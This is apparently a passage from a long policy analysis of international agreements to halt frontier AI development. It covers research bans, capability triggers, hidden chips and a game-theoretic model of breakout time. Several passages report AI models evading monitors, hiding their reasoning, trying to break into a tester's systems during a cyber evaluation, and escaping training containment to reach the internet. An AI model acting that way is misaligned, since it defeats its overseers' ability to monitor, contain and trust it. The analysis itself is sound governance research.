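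These checks would work best against large teams making gradual improvements. Scher and colleagues concede that a project on an alternative to machine learning might need only a few people and ordinary hardware. They may never have worked at a frontier company, so nobody would think to interview them. The checks are therefore weakest against sudden breakthroughs, one of the main reasons for restricting research. They may also miss state research, since a government that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may keep them out of its classified projects too.

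### Plan A would publish the research

Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, would confine frontier training and experiments to data centres monitored by American and Chinese auditors, and make almost all the research public. Anyone could request the code, the prompts or the models' written reasoning. They could also buy compute in these data centres and experiment on the same unfinished models that company researchers use. The models' parameters would stay sealed, even from the companies' own staff.

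To prevent theft of the parameters, the plan limits outgoing data to about one megabyte a second. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take nearly 12 days and use the whole channel, which is copied to a public record. Algorithms take up far less space, so they would become public almost immediately.

Under Plan A, the US and China would limit the pace of algorithmic progress. According to *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, they would also ban "egregiously dangerous research directions" and make the evidence for each ban open to everyone. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that limits on compute would be easier to enforce than limits on algorithms.

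The main drawback of publication is that covert projects get the discoveries too. The transparency plan estimates that about 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak to them. The figure falls to 47 per cent if researchers work inside a secure site and auditors release only edited reports, and to 14 per cent if the researchers may not leave or communicate with anyone outside. These are very rough guesses by people who say they are not security experts. If they are about right, moderate secrecy would prevent less than a third of the leakage, and preventing most of it would require something close to imprisoning the researchers. In the discussion of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one of the plan's authors argues that a covert project would still lack chips, and gives it about a 10 per cent chance of matching top human experts before 2040 without being detected.

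The AI Futures Project accepts the leaks because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects. Regulators now depend on technical advice from company employees, who have a conflict of interest. A Planned Obsolescence post supports this with an example from METR, which recently assessed the risk of AI companies losing control of their models. METR had to justify every question in advance, and for months only a small group of its staff could see the answers. With open research, outsiders could follow up on anything odd and check directly whether a company was following the rules.

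Publication would also weaken the incentive to race. A company would gain little from a dangerous new method, such as having models reason in a form people cannot read, if its rivals could copy it immediately. It might still profit from being first if copying took months.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario draws the opposite conclusion, that penalties for sharing new methods would slow progress more than anything else, because most advances in AI, including the transformer, spread when researchers gave them away. One of the scenario's authors replied that such penalties would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to them if political support appeared and the harms could be reduced. Another participant said that if only the US and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other's knowledge.

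*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, objects that the plan has no procedure for deciding what to ban. In the plan's scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let a model acquire new skills while in use. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents shout and threaten until they agree on a ban. According to the critique, governments are unlikely to sign a deal that leaves such decisions to bargaining power. One of the plan's authors replied that case-by-case bargaining with full information would still be better than the present situation. That may be true, but the MIRI draft does specify who makes these decisions.

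Companies and governments would resist publication as well. The Planned Obsolescence post favours it but concedes that it would destroy extremely valuable intellectual property and give up much of the American lead over China, and expects a more limited system of outside audits instead. In discussion of *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, one of the plan's authors said that Plan A does not depend on total transparency and could work with the edited reports. Starting with those would keep more options open, because governments cannot make research secret again after releasing it.

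### Objections to research bans, and how earlier controls fared

A ban on publishing and teaching restricts speech, which raises a constitutional problem in the US. Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out on their own. No court has settled whether this "born secret" rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

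Nuclear secrecy only partly worked. Soviet spies obtained the American bomb design, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test. Secrecy probably held back countries with fewer spies and scientists, but a country with a design still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to make. AI chips play a similar role in the MIRI draft, except that a better algorithm reduces the number of chips a developer needs, while no leaked design removes the need for nuclear material.

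Cryptography is a closer match, and restrictions on it worked less well. The US classed encryption as a military item and controlled its export until 1996, and it also imposed secrecy orders on hundreds of related patents. Academics still published strong methods from the 1970s onwards, and PGP, a free encryption program released in 1991, soon spread abroad. The controls hampered commercial products more than they contained the knowledge, since anyone with a computer could use it. Controls on AI research would probably fail in the same way once a dangerous model needed only a home computer. Government scientists continued their work in both nuclear physics and cryptography, but the MIRI draft would require government AI researchers to stop too.

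Vague boundaries could also deter legal research. A scientist who wants to train a medical system on fewer scans might find a method that works as well for language models. Scher and colleagues propose that the Research Controls division answer questions about such cases, as a US agency does for nuclear secrets. This would help researchers who ask early, but they would have to describe their ideas to officials from rival states. The Director-General's emergency powers also cover the research restrictions, so a project might become illegal after it has started.

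Barnett warns that researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate. Scher and colleagues expect most researchers to prefer lawful, paid work, so they propose starting by cutting off funding and publication. They also suggest giving researchers an incentive to stay, modeled on the International Science and Technology Center, which was founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. An incentive might keep most of them, but if only a few hundred people are critical to frontier research, an uncooperative country would not need to attract many.

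AI systems that can do research are harder to restrict than human researchers, because inspectors cannot control them through interviews or by tracking jobs. Scher and colleagues want to stop development before such systems exist. If existing models can already do the research, Barnett thinks governments would have to monitor inference, either by checking chips' tasks for AI research or by allowing chips to run only approved models. Plan A would keep AI systems that do AI research inside the monitored research data centres.

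### What people could still do

The MIRI draft and the *Tentative Draft* leave much of today's AI use alone, while Plan A also allows new frontier models.

| Activity | MIRI's draft | *Tentative Draft* | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running existing models | Yes, with monitoring of large clusters | Yes, with monitoring of large clusters | Yes, and new approved models too |
| Training small models | Free up to 10^22 FLOP, with approval up to 10^24 | Free up to 10^22 FLOP, with approval up to 10^24 | Yes |
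| AI for medicine and science | Encouraged, but the cap applies | Yes, but the cap and broader research limits apply | Yes, with logging in dangerous fields |
| Safety research | Yes, within the limits on training and research | Yes, within the limits, with voluntary state funding | Yes, including on frontier models |
| Exceptions to the cap | Technical Body, subject to a US or Chinese veto | Two-thirds of the Executive Council | No fixed cap |

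Miotti's 2023 treaty allows less, since it bans even existing models above its cap. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would still license new general-purpose models. A pause under the Compute Pause Button could interrupt even existing models, because its chip licences expire regardless of what the chips are running.

People may be allowed to use a model without being guaranteed privacy. According to the critique of Plan A, at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide would be available to consumers with a firm promise that nobody keeps their data. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would still work if a much larger share of compute came with that promise.

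### Three borderline cases under the MIRI draft

Suppose a drug company wants to train a protein model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of protein sequences. The run takes 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, just over the cap. The draft encourages drug discovery, but its cap covers every kind of AI, so the company needs an exception. The Director-General can grant one for medical technology if the run seems safe, but may hesitate if the model could also help someone design a pathogen. If the company cut the data to 1.6 trillion tokens, the run would take 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP and need only ordinary approval.

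If a hospital fine-tunes an existing frontier model with 100 billion active parameters on medical records, the draft counts this as post-training, whatever its purpose. Training on 10 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^21 FLOP and needs no approval. Training on 100 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP, so American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run and check that it uses only permitted techniques. Training on 200 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP and is illegal without an exception. Even the smallest run could break the research rules if the hospital used it to develop a new training method that greatly improved general-purpose models.

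The hardest case is a safety team that wants to know whether a monitoring method would still work on a model stronger than any that exists. To build such a model, the team would need either a training run larger than Grok 4's, which was 500 times the cap, or better algorithms, which the draft restricts. The exceptions clause mentions safety evaluations, so the Director-General could in principle allow the run under supervision. But the Director-General would first have to judge it safe to build the most capable model in the world, and either the US or China could veto the exception.

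The team could still study the internal workings of existing models, test their behaviour and fine-tune them within the post-training limit, even if those models were trained far above the cap. But it could not check whether its findings held for stronger systems, and Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in highly capable ones. Plan A would let researchers study those problems on stronger models as they appeared, while the MIRI draft treats building such models as the danger to avoid.

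## Halts triggered by capabilities, and the capacity they need

The MIRI draft would stop developers before anyone knows whether the next model is dangerous, whereas a conditional halt would stop them only once a trigger had been met. A conditional halt therefore requires governments to be able to recognise the danger when it appears, stop training quickly, and check that others have stopped too.

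### From trigger to verified stop

In the earlier example, training runs above 10^25 FLOP halt once a model can do a month of an AI researcher's work. The parties first have to define that trigger by agreeing which tasks count, how many the model must complete, and how much computing time it may use. Testers then measure the model's abilities, preferably several times during training. The developer or the testers report the result to the other parties, and an authorised body decides whether the model has met the condition. If it has, developers stop the runs the agreement covers. Finally, inspectors verify that every large data centre has stopped training, which is difficult if the same chips are still serving customers.

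The halt fails if any step fails. For example, even an excellent test is useless if a company can withhold the result for six months.

The MIRI draft has no capability trigger, but its procedure for suspected violations suggests how fast reporting and adjudication could go. An accused government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and has five days to answer it, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the Executive Council calls for an inspection, the government has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Scher and colleagues hope these deadlines are short enough for states to wait for a ruling before resorting to force. But the Council has no deadline, and its members could argue much longer about a model's abilities than about whether a building contains undeclared chips.

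### Candidate triggers

| Trigger | Evidence that could set it off | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | A model does work that takes a skilled researcher weeks | The danger is indirect, so governments may dispute it |
| Help with biological weapons | Non-experts do much better with the model than without it | Convincing trials are slow |
| Autonomous replication | In a test, a model obtains computing power, copies itself and resists shutdown | Some models that can do this may be harmless |
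| Evasion of oversight | A model gets past its monitors or network restrictions | Successful evasion may leave no trace |
| Serious incident | A model causes harm, or nearly does, in real use | It may come too late |

Automated AI research is arguably the capability that should trigger a halt first. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to build a harmful successor, even if it could do little damage itself. Such a model could keep improving algorithms through inference after training runs stopped, so a halt would have to begin well before models could automate all AI research. Governments may be reluctant to act that early, because a model that writes better training code looks like a useful product. Barnett expects its danger to be less apparent than that of a model with more immediate destructive abilities.

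Tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons are easier to explain to politicians but hard to interpret. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that fails such a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may not be dangerous. A model can answer questions about biology without being able to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti suggests starting from evidence that would persuade policymakers and the public, such as a randomised trial with non-experts, and working back to a practical test. A randomised trial would need a harmless substitute task and would probably take several months.

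Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which the same paper recommends, national AI safety institutes would test any model above the compute threshold at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. If they judged the risk from loss of control, other malfunctions or misuse to be unacceptable, the states would have to ensure that the model's development paused. The treaty sets no capability score that triggers a pause, so the institutes could respond to unforeseen dangers, but developers could also dispute their judgement more easily. The pause appears to cover only the model that failed, so a rival with a slightly weaker model could continue until its own audit.

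Who bears the burden of proof also matters a lot. Righetti's approach assumes that regulators must show a model is dangerous, while Miotti and Wasil want developers to show that it is safe, as is common in high-risk industries. The US nuclear regulator, for instance, has set a goal of less than one chance in 10,000 a year of damage to a reactor's core. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for a frontier model, so a government that insisted on one would in effect ban such models.

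### Triggers compared with fixed caps

A capability trigger measures risk more directly than a compute cap does. Better algorithms, post-training and long inference all weaken a cap, but a good test would detect the capabilities they add, so governments would not have to keep lowering the trigger. A trigger also avoids restricting large but harmless models.

The main advantage of a cap is that a company can calculate a run's compute before it starts, whereas testers need at least a partly trained model. A model may also cross the trigger between two tests. If the compute used in the largest runs grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, and algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, effective compute grows 50-fold a year. It grows about sevenfold between tests six months apart (50^0.5 ≈ 7.1) and about 2.7-fold between tests three months apart. The parties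 would have to set the trigger low enough to leave room for that growth.

A trigger is also harder to agree on. The state with the best model has the most to lose by reporting that the model has reached the trigger, while a state that is behind would gain from an early halt. The most revealing tests need security clearance and access to a model's parameters, so institutes may be able to run them only on models from their own country. *International Agreements on AI Safety* therefore expects institutes to recognise one another's results. Washington would have to accept a Chinese institute's finding that a Chinese model was safe, and vice versa.

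Compute caps and capability tests work better together. The Compute Pause Button and the MIRI draft both use capability tests to adjust a compute threshold. An inaccurate test would then set the cap somewhat too high or too low, but a developer couldn't escape the cap by getting a model to pass the test.

### Whether testers would notice

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Rewording a test can change a model's score significantly, and testers cannot think of every way a model could cause harm. Many of the newest models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read that text for signs of bad intentions. But AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning,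 and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. AISI does not think other methods can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

Specialists had been watching for this decline. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May and drawing on 25 expert interviews, had already described how oversight might degrade.

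Models also cheat in tests. In one cyber evaluation, AISI had set up the task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model tried to get into AISI's testing systems by writing and running code on an outside internet service. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI treats its count of cheating attempts as a minimum because its monitor may miss some.

Cheating of this kind makes a model look more capable than it is and could cause a false alarm. If a model concealed its abilities, testers would miss the trigger. The problem is worst for evasion of oversight, since monitors catch fewer cases as models get better at it. A fall in detected attempts could therefore mean that models had become either safer or much more dangerous.

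Governments can respond to a false alarm by apologising and letting training resume, although several in a row would probably destroy support for the system. A missed trigger is harder to undo because the dangerous model already exists. Ordinary training leaves many copies of a model, as Barnett notes, so governments could not rely on deletion and would have to monitor inference instead.

One answer is to make failed measurement a trigger, so that developers stop when nobody can tell what a model is doing. OpenAI has proposed something close to this. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an article on ai-today.org, the company wants developers to show that their safeguards are adequate at each of a series of capability thresholds, starting with a check on how well people can monitor the model. It has not said where the threshold should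 be or how a developer would pass.

### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

OpenAI halted some of its own training twice in 2026. It first did so because it could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had critical cyber capabilities, as Constantin (2026) reported on 7 August in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites preliminary evidence of such capabilities and a security incident involving the start-up Hugging Face. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources to safety work. OpenAI had released Astra by mid-September.

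The second pause began on 20 September, when an AI agent in a training run reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web but found a gap in the network restrictions. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) places this wider decision around 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer.

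OpenAI said it stopped because its argument that the training was safe depended on the model being unable to reach the live internet and on monitors noticing if it did, and the incident exposed a gap in the protection against internet access. Other agreements could also require a halt when a safety assumption fails. A developer can write down its safety assumptions before a run and let outsiders check them, which is easier than listing every harm a model might cause.

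The company promised to resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and testing the system further. Training restarted on 1 October with no live internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published three weeks later, describes how its strongest models attacked the new containment and found more weaknesses, including new paths to the internet. The kill switch had also failed when OpenAI halted training, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). By November, OpenAI had a system that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

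This episode shows that a frontier company can halt its most advanced training for about six days and then resume it. It is much weaker evidence that several companies could stop together. OpenAI chose the trigger, judged whether its own model had met it and decided when to resume, so it did not have to negotiate with anyone. Outsiders could not independently confirm that the training had stopped. A pause this short also gives rivals little time to catch up, and it shows little about how a company would behave during a year-long halt.

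Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause at a staff meeting earlier that month, but Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement with competitors might be difficult. OpenAI expects to pause again. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under that rule, a run would stop by default if the evidence were missing, without anyone having to prove danger first.

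### Fifteen ways to lose the option

A trigger is useful only if governments can still act when it fires. Barnett identifies 15 ways they could lose that ability, rates how hard each would be to reverse, and sorts them into four groups.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware governance | None | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Subversion of chip monitoring |
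| Erosion of training thresholds | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling | Distributed training; failure of research restrictions | None |
| Dangerous models | Development of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; release of autonomous models | None | None |
| Political feasibility | None | Society's dependence on AI and support for it; geopolitical changes | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak deterrence and enforcement |

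Each of the five in the first column puts knowledge or software into the world that nobody can reliably take back. The release of an autonomous model is the extreme case. Barnett cites a report from the research organisation RAND that considers setting off electromagnetic pulses at high altitude, or shutting down the global internet, to stop such a model. Even these might fail, for example because some data centres are shielded against the pulses.

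Reversible pathways can still be dangerous, because one pathway can cause another. By Barnett's count, eight of the other fourteen pathways could directly lead to the development of a catastrophically dangerous model. One is a refusal to admit inspectors. A government can reverse that refusal a year later, but somebody may have trained the model by then.

Politics can also prevent a halt while inspection is still technically possible. Companies are investing heavily on the assumption that capabilities will keep growing, and people who rely on AI for work or companionship may oppose restraint. A war between the US and China would make negotiation nearly impossible and give both sides a reason to speed up AI development.

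Barnett, who works at MIRI, based these ratings on judgement because nobody can measure how close any pathway is to completion. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model that doesn't exist yet will be able to do. Barnett concludes that governments should prepare early because they may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. The same uncertainty means nobody can show that the window is about to close or that it is still open.

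### Building the capacity before the decision

Verification is probably the slowest part of a halt. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A's monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, concludes that states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. If governments began this work only when a trigger fired, and companies kept training in the meantime, effective compute would grow between 50-fold and 2,500-fold at the rates above. Governments could instead halt training immediately and trust one another to comply, or switch the chips off under inspection, which would also shut down existing AI services.

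Many people inside the companies want governments to start preparing now. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of a real risk that automated research will accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Signatories include Dario Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic, Pachocki of OpenAI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools that could deliberately slow frontier AI development, because no company or country wants to slow down alone. It does not call for a pause. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that companies should begin designing such mechanisms before the government gets involved.

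In the MIRI draft's appendix, Scher and colleagues describe one possible path to developing the tools, in six stages. After initial pledges and chip tracking, the US and China would set up secure channels between senior officials and exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems. The reports would cover each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, and the locations of data centres, but not parameters or algorithms. The two countries would then negotiate limits and test the verification methods, and the full agreement would take effect only in the fourth stage. The last two stages are for solving the problems of superintelligence and eventually building it safely. No stage has a date, so a trigger could fire while governments were still at the second stage.

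Scher and colleagues also say governments could immediately begin funding research on trigger points, rehearsing their response to incidents, and deciding what to do at each milestone before a model reaches it. Barnett adds mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware, and perhaps resident inspectors at AI companies, like those at American nuclear plants.

Some of the engineering has started on a small scale. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the firm's own pilot of a system that repeats computations to check what a data centre has been doing. The pilot ran on one rack of NVIDIA H200 chips, far smaller than a site with 700,000 H100-equivalents, and Amodo has an interest in the field's growth because it sells this kind of engineering. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a testbed of H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat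 the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures. The think tank IFP recommends public testbeds, prize competitions and the construction of one fully verifiable data centre.

Governments have done less. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to share information about AI dangers, which resembles part of the first stage. But according to Condon, Trump told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes".

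### Whether building a brake invites its use

Opponents can object that once the tools for a halt exist, somebody will use them, perhaps for the wrong reasons. A government could shut down a company it disliked, or call a halt after a minor incident because doing so had become easy. Some supporters share part of this worry. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* but warned that a bad implementation could make things worse. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would create some openings for authoritarian rule, though they expect fewer than on the present course. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, predicts that the plan will destroy things its author cares about even if it works. Barnett's analysis gives the objection some support, because governments could use largely the same infrastructure to steer,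 slow or stop AI development.

Barnett replies that preparing for a halt does not commit governments to one. Governments that track chips and learn to monitor them can still let training continue, and the early measures cost relatively little. Governments that do nothing may lose that choice. The lack of a purpose-built mechanism for halting AI development also does not prevent abuse. When the US government wanted Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market in June 2026, it used export controls, which Congress had designed for another purpose.

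The reply works better for some tools than for others. A register of chips or a duty to report capabilities gives governments information, but they would need further legal powers to stop anyone. A remote shutdown built into every chip lets whoever controls it act immediately, and under the Compute Pause Button they could also shut down models already in use. Governments could set up registers and reporting duties now, and leave remote shutdown until they had agreed who could order it and on what evidence. Waiting would reduce the risk of abuse, but it would also make a halt slower if a trigger were met.

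## Secret development and the time left to respond

Governments can enforce a training limit against a cheating state only if they detect the cheating early enough to act. Breakout time is how long the cheating state needs, from the day it starts, to reach a decisive capability. The response window is the time the other parties have to detect the breakout and respond before that point. If a breakout takes twelve months and the others need two months to restart their own programmes, they have to discover it by the tenth month. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, cites a 1989 American assessment of the START nuclear treaty that separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether the cheating was significant, and having countermeasures ready in time. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of AI treaty proposals covers only the first of these tasks.

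### How much compute a state could hide

Plan A expects the US and China to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, this is because most chips sit in giant data centres and many of the others can be traced through sales records. In a summary of an interview about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox write that about 99 per cent of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare.

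The plan's supplement on covert projects estimates that a well-run Chinese project begun a year before the deal could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (an 80 per cent interval) from competent US efforts to stop it, without giving the US unambiguous evidence. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, a co-author explained that the secret project in the scenario has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, which is 0.25 per cent of the roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. The supplement's median estimate is 1.5 million, but it makes no allowance for detection.

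An earlier deal would leave fewer chips to hide, because these figures are shares of a growing total. The interval covers about 20,000 to 280,000 of today's 20.2 million chips, and would cover 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents in the 2029 stock.

Working from public records, Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million of today's chips might remain unaccounted for after a thorough search for their owners. That is 5 per cent of the stock, more than three times the share that Plan A expects to miss. They treat the million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. Governments could account for more chips by demanding records that companies do not publish. But Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites, has so far identified the buildings that house just 15 per cent of the stock.

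Chips also get past existing export controls. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* estimates the amount of compute smuggled into China from two kinds of evidence, how chips leave legitimate supply chains and how many are for sale in China. Every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two resulting estimates can be checked against each other. The evidence includes Bloomberg reporting which suggests that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported. If that is right, the discrepancy at this one company would reach the bottom of Plan A's range for today's stock.

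### Whether a hidden project would be slow

The AI Futures Project argues that a covert project would be too slow to matter for a long time, though it does not claim that it could prevent every one. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* says that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. The project would also struggle to use the legal AI systems for its research, because inference would be monitored under the agreement. Astral Codex Ten reports that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

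In the AI Futures Project's scenario, companies would build superintelligence about a year after the pause's start date if nobody paused. A commenter was therefore baffled that a covert project would need over ten years to do the same work. One of the scenario's authors replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the project would have very little of it. How much that slows research depends on how strongly research speed depends on compute. If speed were proportional to compute, a project with one-thirtieth of the compute would need 30 years to do one year's work. If speed rises only with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, the project would need about five and a half years.

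Leaked algorithms would shorten these times, since Plan A expects about two-thirds of algorithmic progress to reach covert projects. The plan would therefore improve legal AI mainly by adding compute, which a covert project can't copy, while regulators hold back algorithmic progress. Keeping covert projects slow would then depend on restrictions on algorithmic progress, which the plan considers harder to enforce than limits on compute.

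A single algorithmic discovery could matter more than years of leaks. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's Plan A expects researchers to find and publish a learning algorithm that could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another points to the human brain, which by a common estimate performs about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of one H100. By that measure, 1.5 million hidden chips would have the raw computing power of more than a million brains. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* answers that people have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success, so discoveries that work with far less compute than the frontier must be rare. This argument is reasonable for the next few years but much weaker for the late 2030s, when Plan A would have millions of AI systems as capable as top human experts, some of them doing AI research whose results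 are public.

The same author estimates a chance of about 50 per cent that the deal dissolves or badly weakens before 2040, and about 10 per cent that a covert project reaches top-expert AI undetected by then.

### How long a follower needs to catch up

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long two countries can maintain a pause when each could secretly break it. One country leads the other by six months. The risk is that the follower resumes development and overtakes the leader while the leader is still paused.

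The follower advances in two ways. Its own research adds an amount a to its capability each month, and what it learns from the leader closes a share δ of the remaining gap. If the leader has stopped and the gap is G, the gap therefore shrinks by a + δG a month. It starts at G₀ and reaches zero after

T* = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δG₀ ÷ a

u is the ratio of what the follower learns from the leader to what it discovers for itself at the moment the leader stops. Gan uses two judgements from the AI Futures Project, that the follower is about six months behind and that it would need about twelve months to catch a leader that had stopped. Together they imply that u is about 3.9 and δ is about 13 per cent a month (ln(4.9) ÷ 0.132 ≈ 12 months).

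Catching up takes twice as long as the original lag because the follower has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. A follower that had kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months. In Gan's full model, where research speeds up as AI improves, the follower closes 10.6 per cent of the gap each month and initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader, but still needs twelve months to catch up.

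### What makes both countries comply

Gan then gives each country a payoff for every combination of choices. Survival is worth 1 and strategic control another 4, which the countries split equally if both pause or both develop AI. The risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one develops AI and 40 per cent if both do. Pausing subtracts 0.2 from a country's payoff and developing AI subtracts 0.8.

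| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation: both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Breakout: it advances while the other waits | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Race: both advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waiting: it pauses while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

The two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Both prefer cooperation to a race, but each does better by advancing, regardless of what the other does. Without monitoring, both advance, and each gets a payoff of 1.0.

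Monitoring changes the calculation if it would produce m findings a month, on average, against a country that cheats. Over a response window of w months, the cheater then has a probability of e^(−mw) of escaping notice. A country that catches its rival in time will restart its own programme, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. The cheater therefore gets 1.0 if caught and 3.2 otherwise, and compliance is at least as good as cheating if

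1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5

mw ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 0.383

With a twelve-month window, m has to be at least 0.032 findings per month, or one finding every 31 months. Halving the window doubles the minimum m.

The countries must also prefer monitored cooperation to a race. Cooperation gives each country a payoff 1.5 higher than a race does, before subtracting 27m for monitoring, so neither will accept an m above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. With a shorter window, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would reduce each country's payoff by more than cooperation adds.

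### Why the time to respond shrinks

During the pause, neither country's AI improves, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, so a secret programme launched a year into the pause would do its own research twice as fast as one launched on the first day. In the simple formula, doubling a halves u. Catch-up time falls from 12 months for a programme launched on the first day to 8.2 months for one launched after a year and 5.1 months for one launched after two. The full model gives slightly longer times.

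| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff from cooperation after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 24 the countries could still deter each other, but each would get a payoff of 0.70, less than the 1.0 it would get from racing. Catch-up time drops below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that Gan's example no longer supports voluntary cooperation. The leader's capability lead is the same as on the first day, so a government that watched only that lead would see no warning.

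The date moves a long way when the assumptions change.

| Change to the example | Cooperation holds until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| Restarting takes two months | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
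| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It cannot start |

Gan's simulations suggest that matched safety research would cut the risk during a 36-month pause by about a third. This would lower the 10 per cent risk in the payoff table to 6.8 per cent and raise the value of cooperation to 2.6. Cheating would be less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so a window of 5.44 months would be enough. Halving the price of monitoring does more, reducing the critical window to 3.45 months. With that change, the example stops at month 31.8 only because the leader is due to restart before a cheater could catch up.

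The follower in the main example is much weaker than China. It does research as if it had 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute, whereas under the 2026 assumptions in *Compute Forecast*, China has about an eighth of American compute. If both countries devoted the same share to research, China would fall between two of Gan's other cases, one in which cooperation lasts until month 8.0 and one in which it lasts until month 2.5.

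Two evenly matched countries would have even less margin, since any secret progress immediately puts the cheater ahead. Gan therefore considers how large a lead must be to be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, an agreement cannot start at the baseline price of monitoring. If it takes twelve months, cooperation lasts until month 12.4.

### A deterred breakout would still usually succeed

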